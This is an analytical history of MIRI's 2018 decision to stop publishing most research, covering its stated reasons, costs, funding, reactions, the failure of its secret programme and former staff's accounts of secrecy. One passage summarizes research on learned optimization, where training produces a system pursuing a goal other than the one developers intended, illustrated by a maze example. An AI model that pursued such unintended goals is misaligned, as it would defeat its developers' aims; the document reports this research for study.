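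His other practical reason was that working in private can help researchers concentrate. Early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, he wrote, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating a new way of thinking into everybody else's language. Many startup founders had also found it useful to work out of sight. He did not consider this a major reason by itself.

### Thoughts that researchers were afraid to have

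A more unusual argument was that the possibility of publication inhibited researchers' thinking. MIRI's staff knew that an idea about alignment might help capabilities, perhaps five or ten years later and in a way nobody could foresee. According to Soares, this made many of them flinch away from ideas whose implications they hadn't yet thought through, and they usually hadn't, because doing so was a lot of work. He said he had noticed himself flinching in this way.

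Soares feared that the ideas MIRI's researchers were avoiding might include most of the deep ones they were looking for. If researchers look only for ideas they could safely share with everybody, they exclude the many ideas that are only probably safe. A policy of nondisclosure would let them have an idea first, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its effects only if somebody wanted to release it. Soares said that MIRI's staff had gained from postponing such worries even when they later decided the worries had been paranoid or silly.

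His evidence came from closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that nobody would share what they heard, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and take their brainstorming further. These reports are believable, since I would expect people who worry about dangerous ideas to feel this way.

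The reports from the retreats are weak evidence for the policy, though. Soares gave no numbers and did not compare what people achieved in closed and open settings. A retreat also removes ordinary distractions, which might improve brainstorming even if everyone were free to talk about it afterwards. And an organisation can hold private discussions without withholding results by default, since its researchers could talk in confidence for a week and then publish whatever they found to be safe. Soares might have answered that researchers relax fully only if they know that nobody will expect a publication at the end, but the reports don't settle that.

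### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why MIRI could not tell whether its results would be safe to share. He thought it quite plausible that those results would be like interval arithmetic. In interval arithmetic, each step of a calculation produces a lower and an upper bound, rather than a single number that may contain a small rounding error. For example, if a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root lies between 1.37 and 1.45. Working out how to do this properly requires careful thought about errors, but it doesn't make computers any faster. People use interval arithmetic only when they want to be sure that an error is no larger than they assumed.

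A theory of alignment might similarly make AI systems safer without giving anyone a new way to build them. If so, Soares wrote, MIRI should distribute its results as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt and build on them.

But the results might be like probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory alone can't classify pictures of cats, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. If MIRI found concepts as fundamental as those of probability, other people might use them for purposes that MIRI had never considered. Soares thought it much less clear that sharing such results would do good.

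He argued for caution, and possibly for very long delays, because it is very hard to predict which further ideas an insight will lead to. His argument depends on MIRI learning something while it waits, and his own analogy makes that doubtful. It took generations of people, most of them working on other problems, to get from probability theory to neural networks that recognise cats. A small group that had discovered probability theory and kept it private would have had little chance of foreseeing those networks. After five years, MIRI might understand its own ideas better and still not know what thousands of engineers would do with them.

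Soares conceded that this danger matters less if AGI is near. If existing deep learning methods were already close to producing AGI, a new theory would not have time to influence capabilities research, and MIRI's work would matter mostly for what it contributed directly to the safety of deep learning systems. Many people at MIRI thought it at least plausible that AGI would come soon, but opinions there differed, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

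This reason fits oddly with MIRI's first, that it was in a hurry. Speed matters most if AGI is near, but sharing a deep theory is most dangerous if AGI is far off. The two reasons don't contradict each other, because a group that doesn't know when AGI will arrive has to prepare for both possibilities. But if AGI is near, alignment researchers elsewhere also have very little time to use MIRI's results, so secrecy harms their work most in the case where it offers the least protection.

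### The option to release later

MIRI did not intend to keep all its research secret forever, and it expected most of its influence to come from eventually giving AI researchers a clear account of how to build systems that people can align. Until then, nondisclosure let MIRI choose which findings to develop further, with an eye to differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It also let MIRI choose who should hear about each finding. One possible recipient was a project similar to the ideal one MIRI had described in 2017, committed to the common good, with a suitable attitude to security and a serious interest in deconfusion.

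Soares admitted that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time other people have to build on it, and the more likely someone is to have wasted effort finding it independently.

In the 2013 thread, the aim of withholding research was to help safety-minded projects get ahead. By 2018 that aim had almost disappeared from MIRI's stated reasons, and remained mainly in this hope of finding a trustworthy group to share with. Most of the 2018 case was about MIRI's own productivity. Soares expected the policy, on balance, to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

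Of these reasons, only the fear of helping capabilities, together with its effect on researchers' thinking, justifies telling staff not to talk. A researcher who is too busy to write papers can still answer a colleague's questions at a conference or put rough notes online, and someone who wants to concentrate can stop reading comments. If the fear was mistaken, the remaining reasons would support only the much less restrictive policy of not bothering to publish.

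Soares described what he believed, and not necessarily why. He said openly that he was not trying to give an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same, so it makes little sense to criticise the announcement for failing to prove its case. But donors and other researchers had to take much of the policy on trust, just as MIRI was going to show them less of its work.

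### The costs MIRI predicted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder, and said that MIRI expected the costs to be substantial.

| Predicted cost | What MIRI expected |
|---|---|
| Finding and judging new researchers becomes harder, because there are fewer chances to try working together | To offset some of the loss through its recruitment efforts |
| Researchers elsewhere make slower progress without MIRI's insights | Not very worried for now |
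| Visitors and outside researchers give less useful feedback | Probably to pay in full |
| Donors find it harder to tell whether the work deserves support | Probably to pay in full |
| Secrecy brings social costs and practical overhead | Probably to pay in full |

MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, but it now thought it could accept them. Outreach had seemed more important before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico where AI researchers discussed safety, and many other people had since taken it up. Money was also less of a problem. In the 2017 appeal, MIRI reported raising about $3.16 million that year, including large gifts, against a budget of roughly $1.9 million.

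Most of the drawbacks on the list affect MIRI itself. The main drawback for everyone else is that other researchers make slower progress. This troubled Soares least, because he thought they had little use for MIRI's early ideas. If he was right, the policy did little harm to alignment research as a whole; otherwise, MIRI underestimated the drawback that matters most to the case for secrecy.

### First reactions

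On 28 November 2018, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings, and its decision as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told the reporter that it was useful for one organisation to try this, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI's own charter already said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Clark's hope was reasonable, but a secret research programme is hard to learn from, because outsiders can see how much the organisation publishes but not what it would have published otherwise or what harm it has avoided.

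Rob Bensinger, MIRI's communications manager, shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), where commenters were mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field, but made sense for an organisation that wanted only to make research progress. The argument about researchers' inhibitions surprised him most, and he asked whether it matched other people's experience. Davidmanheim said it did, because people who work on biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain attacks, in case they give somebody the idea. He thought having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses was a real drawback.

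The policy might hurt outside researchers such as TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world. He said it would be frustrating to spend his time duplicating insights MIRI already had about some new kind of optimisation, but he understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial.

Donald Hobson said MIRI had not considered people who were still too young or inexperienced to do the research. He argued that if AGI was some way off, many of those who would make the important discoveries had not yet entered the field. They were learning from MIRI's published work, and any who later joined MIRI would already have been thinking along the right lines for years. Hobson accepted that MIRI shouldn't broadcast every discussion, but suggested that it put material online once it understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe.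 If papers took too long, he thought, dedicated readers would make do with rough scraps. This is a good answer to the complaint that writing takes time, but it doesn't address the worry about hazards, because MIRI doubted that it could know so soon what was safe.

Another commenter, John_Maxwell, gave an example of the feedback MIRI stood to lose. He thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" both for finding the inputs that maximise or minimise a function and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He suspected that the two had little in common and usually required different algorithms. He could criticise this concept, which was central to the secret programme, only because Soares had used the word in public. Charlie Steiner doubted that any alternative to neural networks could avoid being complicated, because recognising a cat is a complicated task.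 As an outsider, he then had to guess what MIRI might be attempting.

John_Maxwell also partly supported having separate groups, citing an account of a NASA practice in which three teams independently write software to the same specification. The spacecraft runs all three programs and follows the majority, since they are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. Several alignment teams might catch one another's mistakes in the same way. Secrecy helps keep teams independent, but they can't catch one another's mistakes until they compare their work, which nondisclosure makes difficult.

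### What Soares said about the policy a year later

In late 2019 Evan Hubinger, who had studied how trained AI systems might develop aims of their own, joined MIRI and announced that his research would remain public by default. MIRI had agreed that his work was a reasonable exception to its policy. He planned to review results for possible harm and publish anything that did not seem to pose a meaningful risk, which was close to the ordinary norm for publishing research.

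A comment on Hubinger's post went further, saying that if all the researchers involved in a programme think it should obviously be public, then it should be, without a lot of bureaucracy. The comment said the policy was there to help researchers, not to make them "jump through hoops". MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) identifies Soares as the author of a comment on how MIRI practised nondisclosure, and directs readers to it alongside Hubinger's post.

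This rule is looser than the one in the 2018 announcement, which usually required a specific benefit to safety before a release. It was now enough for everybody involved to think the answer was obvious. The process was also less bureaucratic than the irritating one Soares had described for the closed retreats. MIRI may have relaxed the rule during the year, or the announcement may have made it sound stricter than Soares intended.

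Soares warned that machine learning researchers still rarely treated nondisclosure as a real option and had many social reasons to publish. He expected many of them to decide too quickly that a result was obviously safe. He wanted MIRI to be a place where choosing not to publish was socially comfortable as well as officially permitted. He also predicted that researchers who were somewhat uneasy about publishing would benefit greatly from a policy like MIRI's.

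Requiring everyone to agree still favours withholding, though less strongly than the vetoes that Bostrom and colleagues warned about, because MIRI could still release a result that one colleague doubted. Soares seems to have accepted this bias deliberately, to offset the pressure to publish. Whether the bias was the right size depended on whether the pressure to publish or the pressure to withhold was stronger inside MIRI, where, unlike in the rest of machine learning, leaders had already chosen caution.

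## What the policy cost and what the withheld research produced, 2018 to 2020

When MIRI stopped publishing most of its research, it expected to have more trouble recruiting, raising money and getting useful feedback. It also accepted that researchers elsewhere might make slower progress. Two years later outsiders could check some of these predictions, though mostly from MIRI's own figures. By then MIRI had given up on the main programme it was keeping secret.

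### Recruitment

MIRI came close to its hiring goal. At the end of 2017, it planned to hire around ten research staff within two years. MIRI (2019) reported in a December 2019 appeal for donations that it had eight more researchers than before and that a ninth would start in February, bringing the research team to 20. It expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

MIRI found many of its job candidates through workshops. It ran these four-day events about the risks of AI with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and invited mathematicians and computer scientists. It held eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer who had joined MIRI in 2018, went to eight or ten of them, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with computer scientists like those he knew. MIRI said his connections helped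 greatly with recruiting.

Secrecy may have made hiring harder even though MIRI nearly met its target. MIRI's spending was growing quickly, from about $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019, and it might have hired more people, or different ones, if candidates could have read its latest results. MIRI had hoped its recruitment efforts would offset some of the damage to hiring, and they seem to have done so, but the workshops and other outreach took time away from research. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the undisclosed research, spent about half of his time on recruitment and outreach.

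Workshops were less helpful to people who were not yet good enough for MIRI to hire. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, later asked how anyone could reach that standard. Someone replied that competent people interested in alignment could easily get a grant to study it. Even with a grant, a student still can't read the research MIRI has withheld, which was Donald Hobson's complaint in 2018.

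### Money

MIRI opened a fundraiser on 26 November 2018, four days after announcing the policy. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018). That was nearly twice the first target of $500,000 but about $250,000 short of the second target of $1.2 million. The policy put off at least one regular donor, but nobody knows how much MIRI would have raised without it.

Large funders gave MIRI more than before. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had promised it $3.75 million over three years, an average of $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy made a second grant in February 2019, increased it that November, and made a third grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI (2020) estimated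 to be roughly 60% of its expected budget.

The policy does not seem to have changed Open Philanthropy's opinion much. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2020 grant, it said that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, gave MIRI $903,000 in 2020, including $563,000 awarded late in the year. All other contributors together gave about $1.1 million. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it had already received so much (MIRI, 2020).

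Secrecy therefore did not leave MIRI short of money, but it made MIRI depend more on donors who were willing to trust it. A funder that gives millions can ask questions in private and pay an expert to check the answers, but most of the 345 people who gave in 2018 could not do either.

### Judging research that donors could not read

The regular donor who stopped giving was Larks, a pseudonymous investor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year for other donors. He compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent. In his review of 2018, he wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*, and that he found this very awkward to deal with.

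Larks thought the case for secrecy was reasonable. If donors refused to fund secret work, researchers would have a financial reason to reveal dangerous information. But if donors funded anyone who said their work was important and had to be secret, charlatans would take advantage of them. An organisation might also have nothing worth publishing, or might enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets. In 2019 he added that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless work. He didn't accuse MIRI of this, and he thanked its staff for giving him a lot of their time, but he complained that he had no way to tell whether it was true of them.

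Larks considered a few ways around the problem. Donors could support only people whose moral code they understood and trusted, but he did not think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. Or a few major donors could read the secret research and tell everyone else whether it deserved support, though he had not heard of MIRI doing this. Having donors read the research seems the most practical of his ideas, since a reader who promises confidentiality adds little to the risk of a leak. It would also have been a modest change for Open Philanthropy, which had already relied on an anonymous expert's opinion of MIRI's published work.

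Larks had given to MIRI for many years because he considered its research groundbreaking and thought nobody else would do it. In both 2018 and 2019, he decided that he could not in good faith give again, citing the lack of disclosure. He also mentioned MIRI's large budget. In 2018 he gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small nonprofit. In 2020 he still saw strong arguments for the policy but found MIRI very difficult to evaluate, as before.

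Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, thought he was being too strict. She agreed that donors should judge an organisation only by what it publishes, but not that secrecy should disqualify it, since donors can still judge the published work. She compared secret research to a charity's spending on management, which does no direct good but is a poor measure of how much good the charity does. The policy had little effect on Kosoy, who published most of her work and did not pursue research she thought would increase risk.

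Kosoy's rule is sound, and a charity could rate well under it even if it kept half its work secret. If MIRI spent $6 million and its published research alone was worth more than anything else a donor could buy for $6 million, the donor should give to MIRI. But secret research counts for nothing under the rule, so an organisation that keeps most of its work private will usually rate below an equally good one that publishes most of its work. Larks came to apply a similar rule. When MIRI abandoned its main secret programme, he wrote that the news hardly changed his opinion, because he had never given MIRI much credit for the programme.

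A reader on LessWrong defended MIRI differently, saying that outsiders had hardly checked its work even when it was public. Most academics and companies had taken no interest. A few people, such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with it, but Christiano and Dai had mostly said they didn't see why the approach would succeed. The reader was also amused that Larks suspected MIRI of having no good research and then complained that it was hiding the field's best, though someone who can't see the research has reason to worry about both. Another reader pointed out that openness had mattered at least once, when Open Philanthropy asked people to evaluate MIRI's work and made its large grant because of *Logical Induction*.

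### Peer review and outside feedback

MIRI's thin record of peer-reviewed publication was a problem before the policy existed. *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a post by an academic philosopher of science, criticised Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy had explained an earlier grant of $500,000 at length, but its explanation of the larger one was very brief and said that an anonymous expert thought highly of *Logical Induction*. The philosopher objected that the paper had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. MIRI's website listed no journal articles since 2015, and five papers in conference proceedings for 2016 but none for 2017.

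Open Philanthropy told the philosopher that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. The post argued that a panel of experts should have assessed the project, and that a research group's publications are an important sign of whether it can do what it proposes. One enthusiastic reviewer is a weak basis for such a large grant. Larks also warned that outsiders might find MIRI's research harder and harder to follow, because in 2017 it was putting much of its work on an online forum without turning it into papers.

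MIRI's academic record improved in one respect under the policy, through two papers it had already released in some version by the end of 2017. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, on decision theory, and the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a paper by Kosoy and Alex Appel about assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements when there isn't time to work out the answer. The gap reflects how long journals take, so neither paper is evidence of how well research went in private.

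Two academic philosophers criticised MIRI's decision theory in 2019. Larks thought most of their criticisms failed, but he was convinced by their evidence that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they attacked. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophy. Secrecy can't have been the original cause, because MIRI had published the theory in 2017.

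MIRI had expected to lose useful feedback from outsiders, and Kmett's experience suggests that it did for some kinds of work. He wrote that some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work "behind closed doors", because he needed a lot more outside feedback. Soares gave him a lot of freedom to choose his projects, so he could do this work in the open and help with the secret programme when it touched on something he knew about. Kmett writes tools for programmers, who can try them and report what breaks. A theorist with a half-formed idea might get less from strangers, as the LessWrong reader's account of the open years suggests.

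### The research MIRI did publish

MIRI still published a fair amount of theory. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had written *Embedded Agency*, the introduction to agents that are part of the world they reason about, shortly before the policy began, and they expanded it in 2020. The same LessWrong reader said it was the first thing that gave them a sense of what guided MIRI's technical research. The reader had spent years on the earlier papers and thought most of that time wasted. They also remembered MIRI writing many formal papers for the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that hardly anyone read or built on. This account gives some support to Soares's view that outsiders gained little from MIRI's unfinished ideas, but it also shows how much they could gain once somebody explained the ideas well.

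Evan Hubinger published *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019 with several colleagues, including researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. The paper is about cases where training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may not be the goal the developers had in mind. For example, if the exit is green in every maze a program trains on, the program may learn to look for green things instead of exits, and nobody will notice until it meets a maze with a red exit. The paper suggests that training in more varied environments is one condition that makes such systems more likely to arise. Hubinger joined MIRI's research staff later that year and kept his work public, so this line of research was never part of the secret programme.

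MIRI considered two other pieces of work its most interesting public research of 2020. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. A standard model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with set channels through which the agent observes and acts. Garrabrant treated the boundary as a choice about how to describe a situation. A company, for instance, could be described as a single agent or as many employees, each an agent whose environment includes the others. His theory can be used to compare such descriptions and to say when one agent is part of another.

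The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well, which works best if one of them is true. But a real agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so the truth may be too complicated for it to consider. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason in that position. Kosoy hoped it would let researchers apply the mathematics of learning to many problems where that had seemed impossible.

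Nobody could judge the quality of MIRI's private research from this public work. MIRI warned that its public research was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole", and said that most of the work in its other programmes was also nondisclosed by default. The public work came disproportionately from people who preferred to publish, such as Kosoy and Hubinger, and much of it was abstract mathematics. The main secret programme was much closer to engineering, so Garrabrant's success with Cartesian frames is little evidence of how that programme was going.

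### The programme fails

At the end of 2019, the only news of the main programme was Soares's impression of it. He told MIRI's donors that progress had been slower than he expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. He might notice, for instance, that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked or arranged, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusions, but he expected exciting results on the central problems of alignment "reasonably soon".

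The LessWrong reader was glad to have even this much information. Without such reports, they wrote, they would have to plan around MIRI for perhaps five years and might only then learn that its researchers had been losing faith throughout.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know why it had failed, but thought that MIRI might have carried out the work badly, that the problem might simply be very hard, or that the underlying theory might have been wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. Given how soon he thought AGI might arrive, Soares preferred to look for something with a better chance of success.

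Many of MIRI's staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few were trying to rescue the projects. Others moved to new experiments or left. Larks reported a year later that most of the engineers had gone, although the recruitment drive had nearly met its target. By the end of 2022 MIRI had only 11 people on its payroll, according to *What is MIRI currently doing*, a question an outsider posted on LessWrong in December 2024.

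MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020. MIRI described the secret programme as its largest focus, but the programme cost less than the total, which also covered public research, workshops and moving staff out of Berkeley during the COVID-19 pandemic. In comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion, called the "research push of 2020/2021" the right bet but said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The dates don't quite match the secret programme's, and Sabien may have meant a later project, but the description of an ambitious attempt by many people at a speculative idea would also suit the secret programme.

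Sabien also thought that MIRI's estimates of whether its projects will work out are fairly accurate. Few of these forecasts are public, so outsiders have little way to check. One that is public, Soares's forecast at the end of 2019, was too optimistic.

### Did secrecy contribute to the failure?

Soares did not list secrecy among his possible explanations, but it could have played a part in any of them.

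| Soares's possible explanation | How secrecy might have contributed | What would be evidence of this |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI carried out the work badly | Few outside engineers or mathematicians could suggest better methods | Experts who read the notes quickly see a better way to do it |
| The problem is very hard | Only a small team could work on it | Newcomers make progress soon after seeing the work |
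| The theory was wrong | Outsiders could not look for the flaw | Outsiders soon find a mistake that MIRI missed for years |

The programme's failure alone is almost no evidence of whether secrecy harmed it, because such an ambitious programme would probably have failed in the open too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had a 10% chance of success if MIRI published as it went along and a 5% chance if it did not. Secrecy would then have halved the chance of success, but raised the chance of failure only from 90% to 95%. Someone who first thought it equally likely that secrecy did this much harm or none should, after learning of the failure, put the chance of harm at about 51%.

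Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that secrecy was the main cause. MIRI had plenty of money and had hired nearly as many researchers as it wanted, so it probably did not fail for lack of resources. Its earlier research was public and still received little detailed criticism. Outsiders were also unlikely to rescue the programme in two years, since they would first have had to understand ideas that MIRI's own researchers were still struggling to make clear.

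Soares's example of order theory, however, suggests that secrecy might have slowed the work. Order theory is an established subject, and a mathematician who already knew it might have recognised the three problems sooner. MIRI employed some very able mathematicians, but a group of 20 people can't know every field. Soares's description was brief and, as he admitted, extremely abstract, so we can't tell from it whether any delay lasted a week or a year.

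Many of MIRI's researchers spent the pandemic year of 2020 living and working together in small groups in the countryside. MIRI reported that they tested their ideas more quickly there, tried more experiments that could settle an important question, and changed direction more often. The biggest change of direction was away from the secret programme. So the researchers may have needed faster feedback than they were getting in Berkeley. They got it by spending more time with one another rather than by showing their work to outsiders, which is consistent with what Soares had said about closed retreats. But they might have given up the programme in 2020 wherever they lived.

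Secrecy may have delayed the discovery that the research had failed, without causing the failure. Outside critics who had seen the theory might have persuaded MIRI to drop it in 2019, which would have saved many people a year of work. They might equally have misunderstood it, as readers of MIRI's earlier papers often did, and MIRI might have ignored them.

MIRI could learn more about this without publishing anything, by giving its notes to a few trusted experts who had no part in the programme and seeing how long they took to find what went wrong. If they found in a week a mistake MIRI had missed for three years, secrecy had held the research back considerably. If they got stuck in the same places, the problem was probably just hard. Outsiders can't run this test, because they have neither the notes nor a record of when MIRI's researchers first had each idea and first doubted it. Even Soares,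 who had both, was unsure what had gone wrong.

### The missing account of the failure

MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the programme since. The 2020 announcement repeated the programme's general aims but did not describe the experiments, the obstacles or the parts of the theory that had come to look doubtful. A year after mentioning his solution to one of MIRI's older problems, Soares had still not published it. The problem was how an AI system could trust a successor that reasons as well as it does. In 2024, after MIRI had turned to public advocacy, the outsider who asked about it found only a few papers on its website, from 2015, 2020 and 2021.

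MIRI's silence about its failures may have done more harm to other researchers than its secrecy about work in progress. If the programme produced little of value, they missed few useful results, but they did miss the chance to learn what doesn't work. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that for some areas of research, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or why those attempts had failed. Yudkowsky had pointed to a few published papers that he considered failures, but as far as the critic knew, MIRI had never gone through its own approaches in the same way. This left others to either repeat MIRI's mistakes or take its word that an approach was hopeless. The critic thought it also discouraged unusual ideas, since anyone who had one might assume that MIRI had secretly tried it already.

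The risk of publishing an account now depends on which of Soares's explanations is right. If the theory was wrong, publication would warn others away from it at little risk. If the theory was sound but MIRI carried it out badly, a more capable group might read the account and succeed, which could produce the kind of powerful new way to build AI that MIRI originally feared. Some of its staff still had hope for the theory in 2020, so MIRI had a consistent reason to stay silent. It may also have had no one willing to spend months writing up a failure.

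In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a would-be donor asked for a list of MIRI's projects and what each had cost, with only the hours and general type of work for any that were too dangerous to describe. Sabien answered that MIRI didn't publish full lists because it wanted the freedom to try many odd things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. Sabien thought that donors who preferred to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. That is a fair warning to donors, but it also means that MIRI withholds some information for reasons unrelated to information hazards.

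Larks knew of something MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish, for reasons similar to those behind the later policy. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether everyone there had forgotten about it.

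## Researchers' accounts of working under secrecy at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, published two long posts in 2021 about secrecy there. A small team of MIRI researchers, mentored by Nate Soares from September 2022 to September 2023, publicly discussed its own experience of secrecy as the project was ending. Neither Taylor nor anyone on the team worked on MIRI's main secret programme. Taylor left 17 months before MIRI announced its secrecy policy, and the team started almost two years after MIRI gave up the programme. But Taylor and the team ran into some of the same problems, and both had to deal mainly with Soares.

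### The rule against asking colleagues about their work

Taylor turned down a job at Google to join MIRI, where she helped develop logical induction. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) writes that the change to secrecy came in 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues started secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She recalls that MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that they had one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects.

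Soares, who was that executive, remembered it differently. Some researchers had wanted to do closed research, and the staff then argued at length about how much of it should be private. A project's leader could keep its results and general direction private, but it was less clear whether each project could decide for itself to reveal who was working on it. Soares remembered telling a group of researchers to come to him if they had trouble, because he hoped they would stop discussing privacy and go back to research. Taylor answered that she had heard the rule from management at a meeting and had complained about it. She thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards, and acknowledged that not everyone remembered it. Both may be roughly right, since a boss's suggestion can easily sound like a rule.

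Some readers were shocked that MIRI would keep secrets from its own staff. Others pointed out that this is normal in military and intelligence work. People with security clearances can't discuss a classified project with a colleague who has no need to know about it, and sometimes can't admit that the project exists. One reader explained that this doesn't imply distrust, because even reliable people occasionally make mistakes, and they can't leak what they don't know. Another suggested that an organisation should set up such rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late.

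Taylor accepted that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, for example if MIRI wanted to hide that it was combining two particular AI techniques. But she objected that the rule against asking hid only who had a secret. Nobody could work out how to build AGI by noticing which colleagues had stopped talking at the same time, and anyone who tried would learn more from published papers. MIRI could have let people say they were on a secret project without saying which one. Because the rule served its stated purpose so badly, Taylor inferred that it had another purpose, such as keeping researchers isolated and easier to control.

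Her criticism of the rule is stronger than her inference about the motive. The question that Soares remembered suggests an innocent explanation. If researchers on open projects talk freely about their work, anyone who declines to answer is obviously on a secret project. Hiding this requires everyone to decline, including people with nothing to hide. The reasoning is logical, but the rule restricts conversations about research that was never secret in order to protect a fact of little value.

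Those conversations can be hard to replace. A group of 15 researchers contains 105 possible pairs, and under the rule Taylor described, one busy executive would have to notice which pairs should talk. He could probably match two people working on the same problem, but he would be less likely to see that someone's unrelated project contained mathematics that a colleague needed.

### Secrecy about the reasons for secrecy

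Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. People around her discouraged it, saying that a real conversation about the subject among LessWrong's readers and their friends would make AI arrive sooner. A forecast contains no new technique, so any danger would come from the attention it attracted. Taylor expected AGI later than MIRI's leaders did, so her post seems unlikely to have started a race, though the replies might have caused more excitement than the post itself. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous they were.

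In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor complained that MIRI constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing could do, but not about the good it could do or the harm of concealment. Anyone who counts only the harm of publishing will always decide to withhold. She thought MIRI had put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace, and that this was a losing strategy for a group trying to solve alignment before others built AGI. A friend of hers visited MIRI and concluded that it cared more about not being responsible for dangerous AI than about bringing about safe AI.

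She could not check whether the secrecy was justified, because MIRI's rules also covered the information she would have needed. Outside donors had the same difficulty, but she had it even though she had a relevant degree and had been an employee there for two years.

Taylor's clearest example is a conversation with Soares. As she remembered it, he told her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available and somebody only had to put them together. He would not say how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She took him to mean that he knew of a design that would work. Soares remembered Taylor arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes. He said he had replied in exasperation that, for all they knew, the missing insights were already in the literature, but had not meant that this was likely or that he had found them. Taylor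 corrected her post but still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

Misunderstandings like this happen everywhere, but secrecy makes them harder to clear up. Normally, Taylor could have asked which pieces Soares had in mind and would have quickly learned that Soares had no design. At MIRI, a refusal to answer could mean that Soares had a dangerous idea, had a vague one, or was just being careful.

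Soares thought that Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered but had misconstrued several conversations, and he said that miscommunication was regular during her last months at MIRI. He later called many of her claims true at the root but "weirdly distorted". One commenter put the chance that any of her summaries misrepresented the speaker at more than 50%. Taylor was writing four years after the events, and she admitted that wanting to protect a friend from blame had made her second post more like a lawyer's argument. She corrected that post in several places after people objected. Her account of the rule against asking is more reliable than her account of the AGI conversation, because Soares remembered a dispute about the same subject and disagreed mainly about how formal its outcome was.

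Taylor believes that secrecy contributed to a severe mental health crisis she had in autumn 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI. She had spent more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could help to destroy the world, and she felt unable to discuss her doubts. The only help with the strain that she could recall MIRI's leaders offering was an introduction to someone who could teach her how to keep secrets. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, instead blamed drugs and the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics to which she belonged, though he said he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. Taylor replied that the circle's central figure was only a small part of what had influenced her, and that she had tried psychedelic drugs before she talked with him much. Outsiders can't determine what caused the crisis, but her criticisms of the rules as a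 way to organise research don't depend on the answer.

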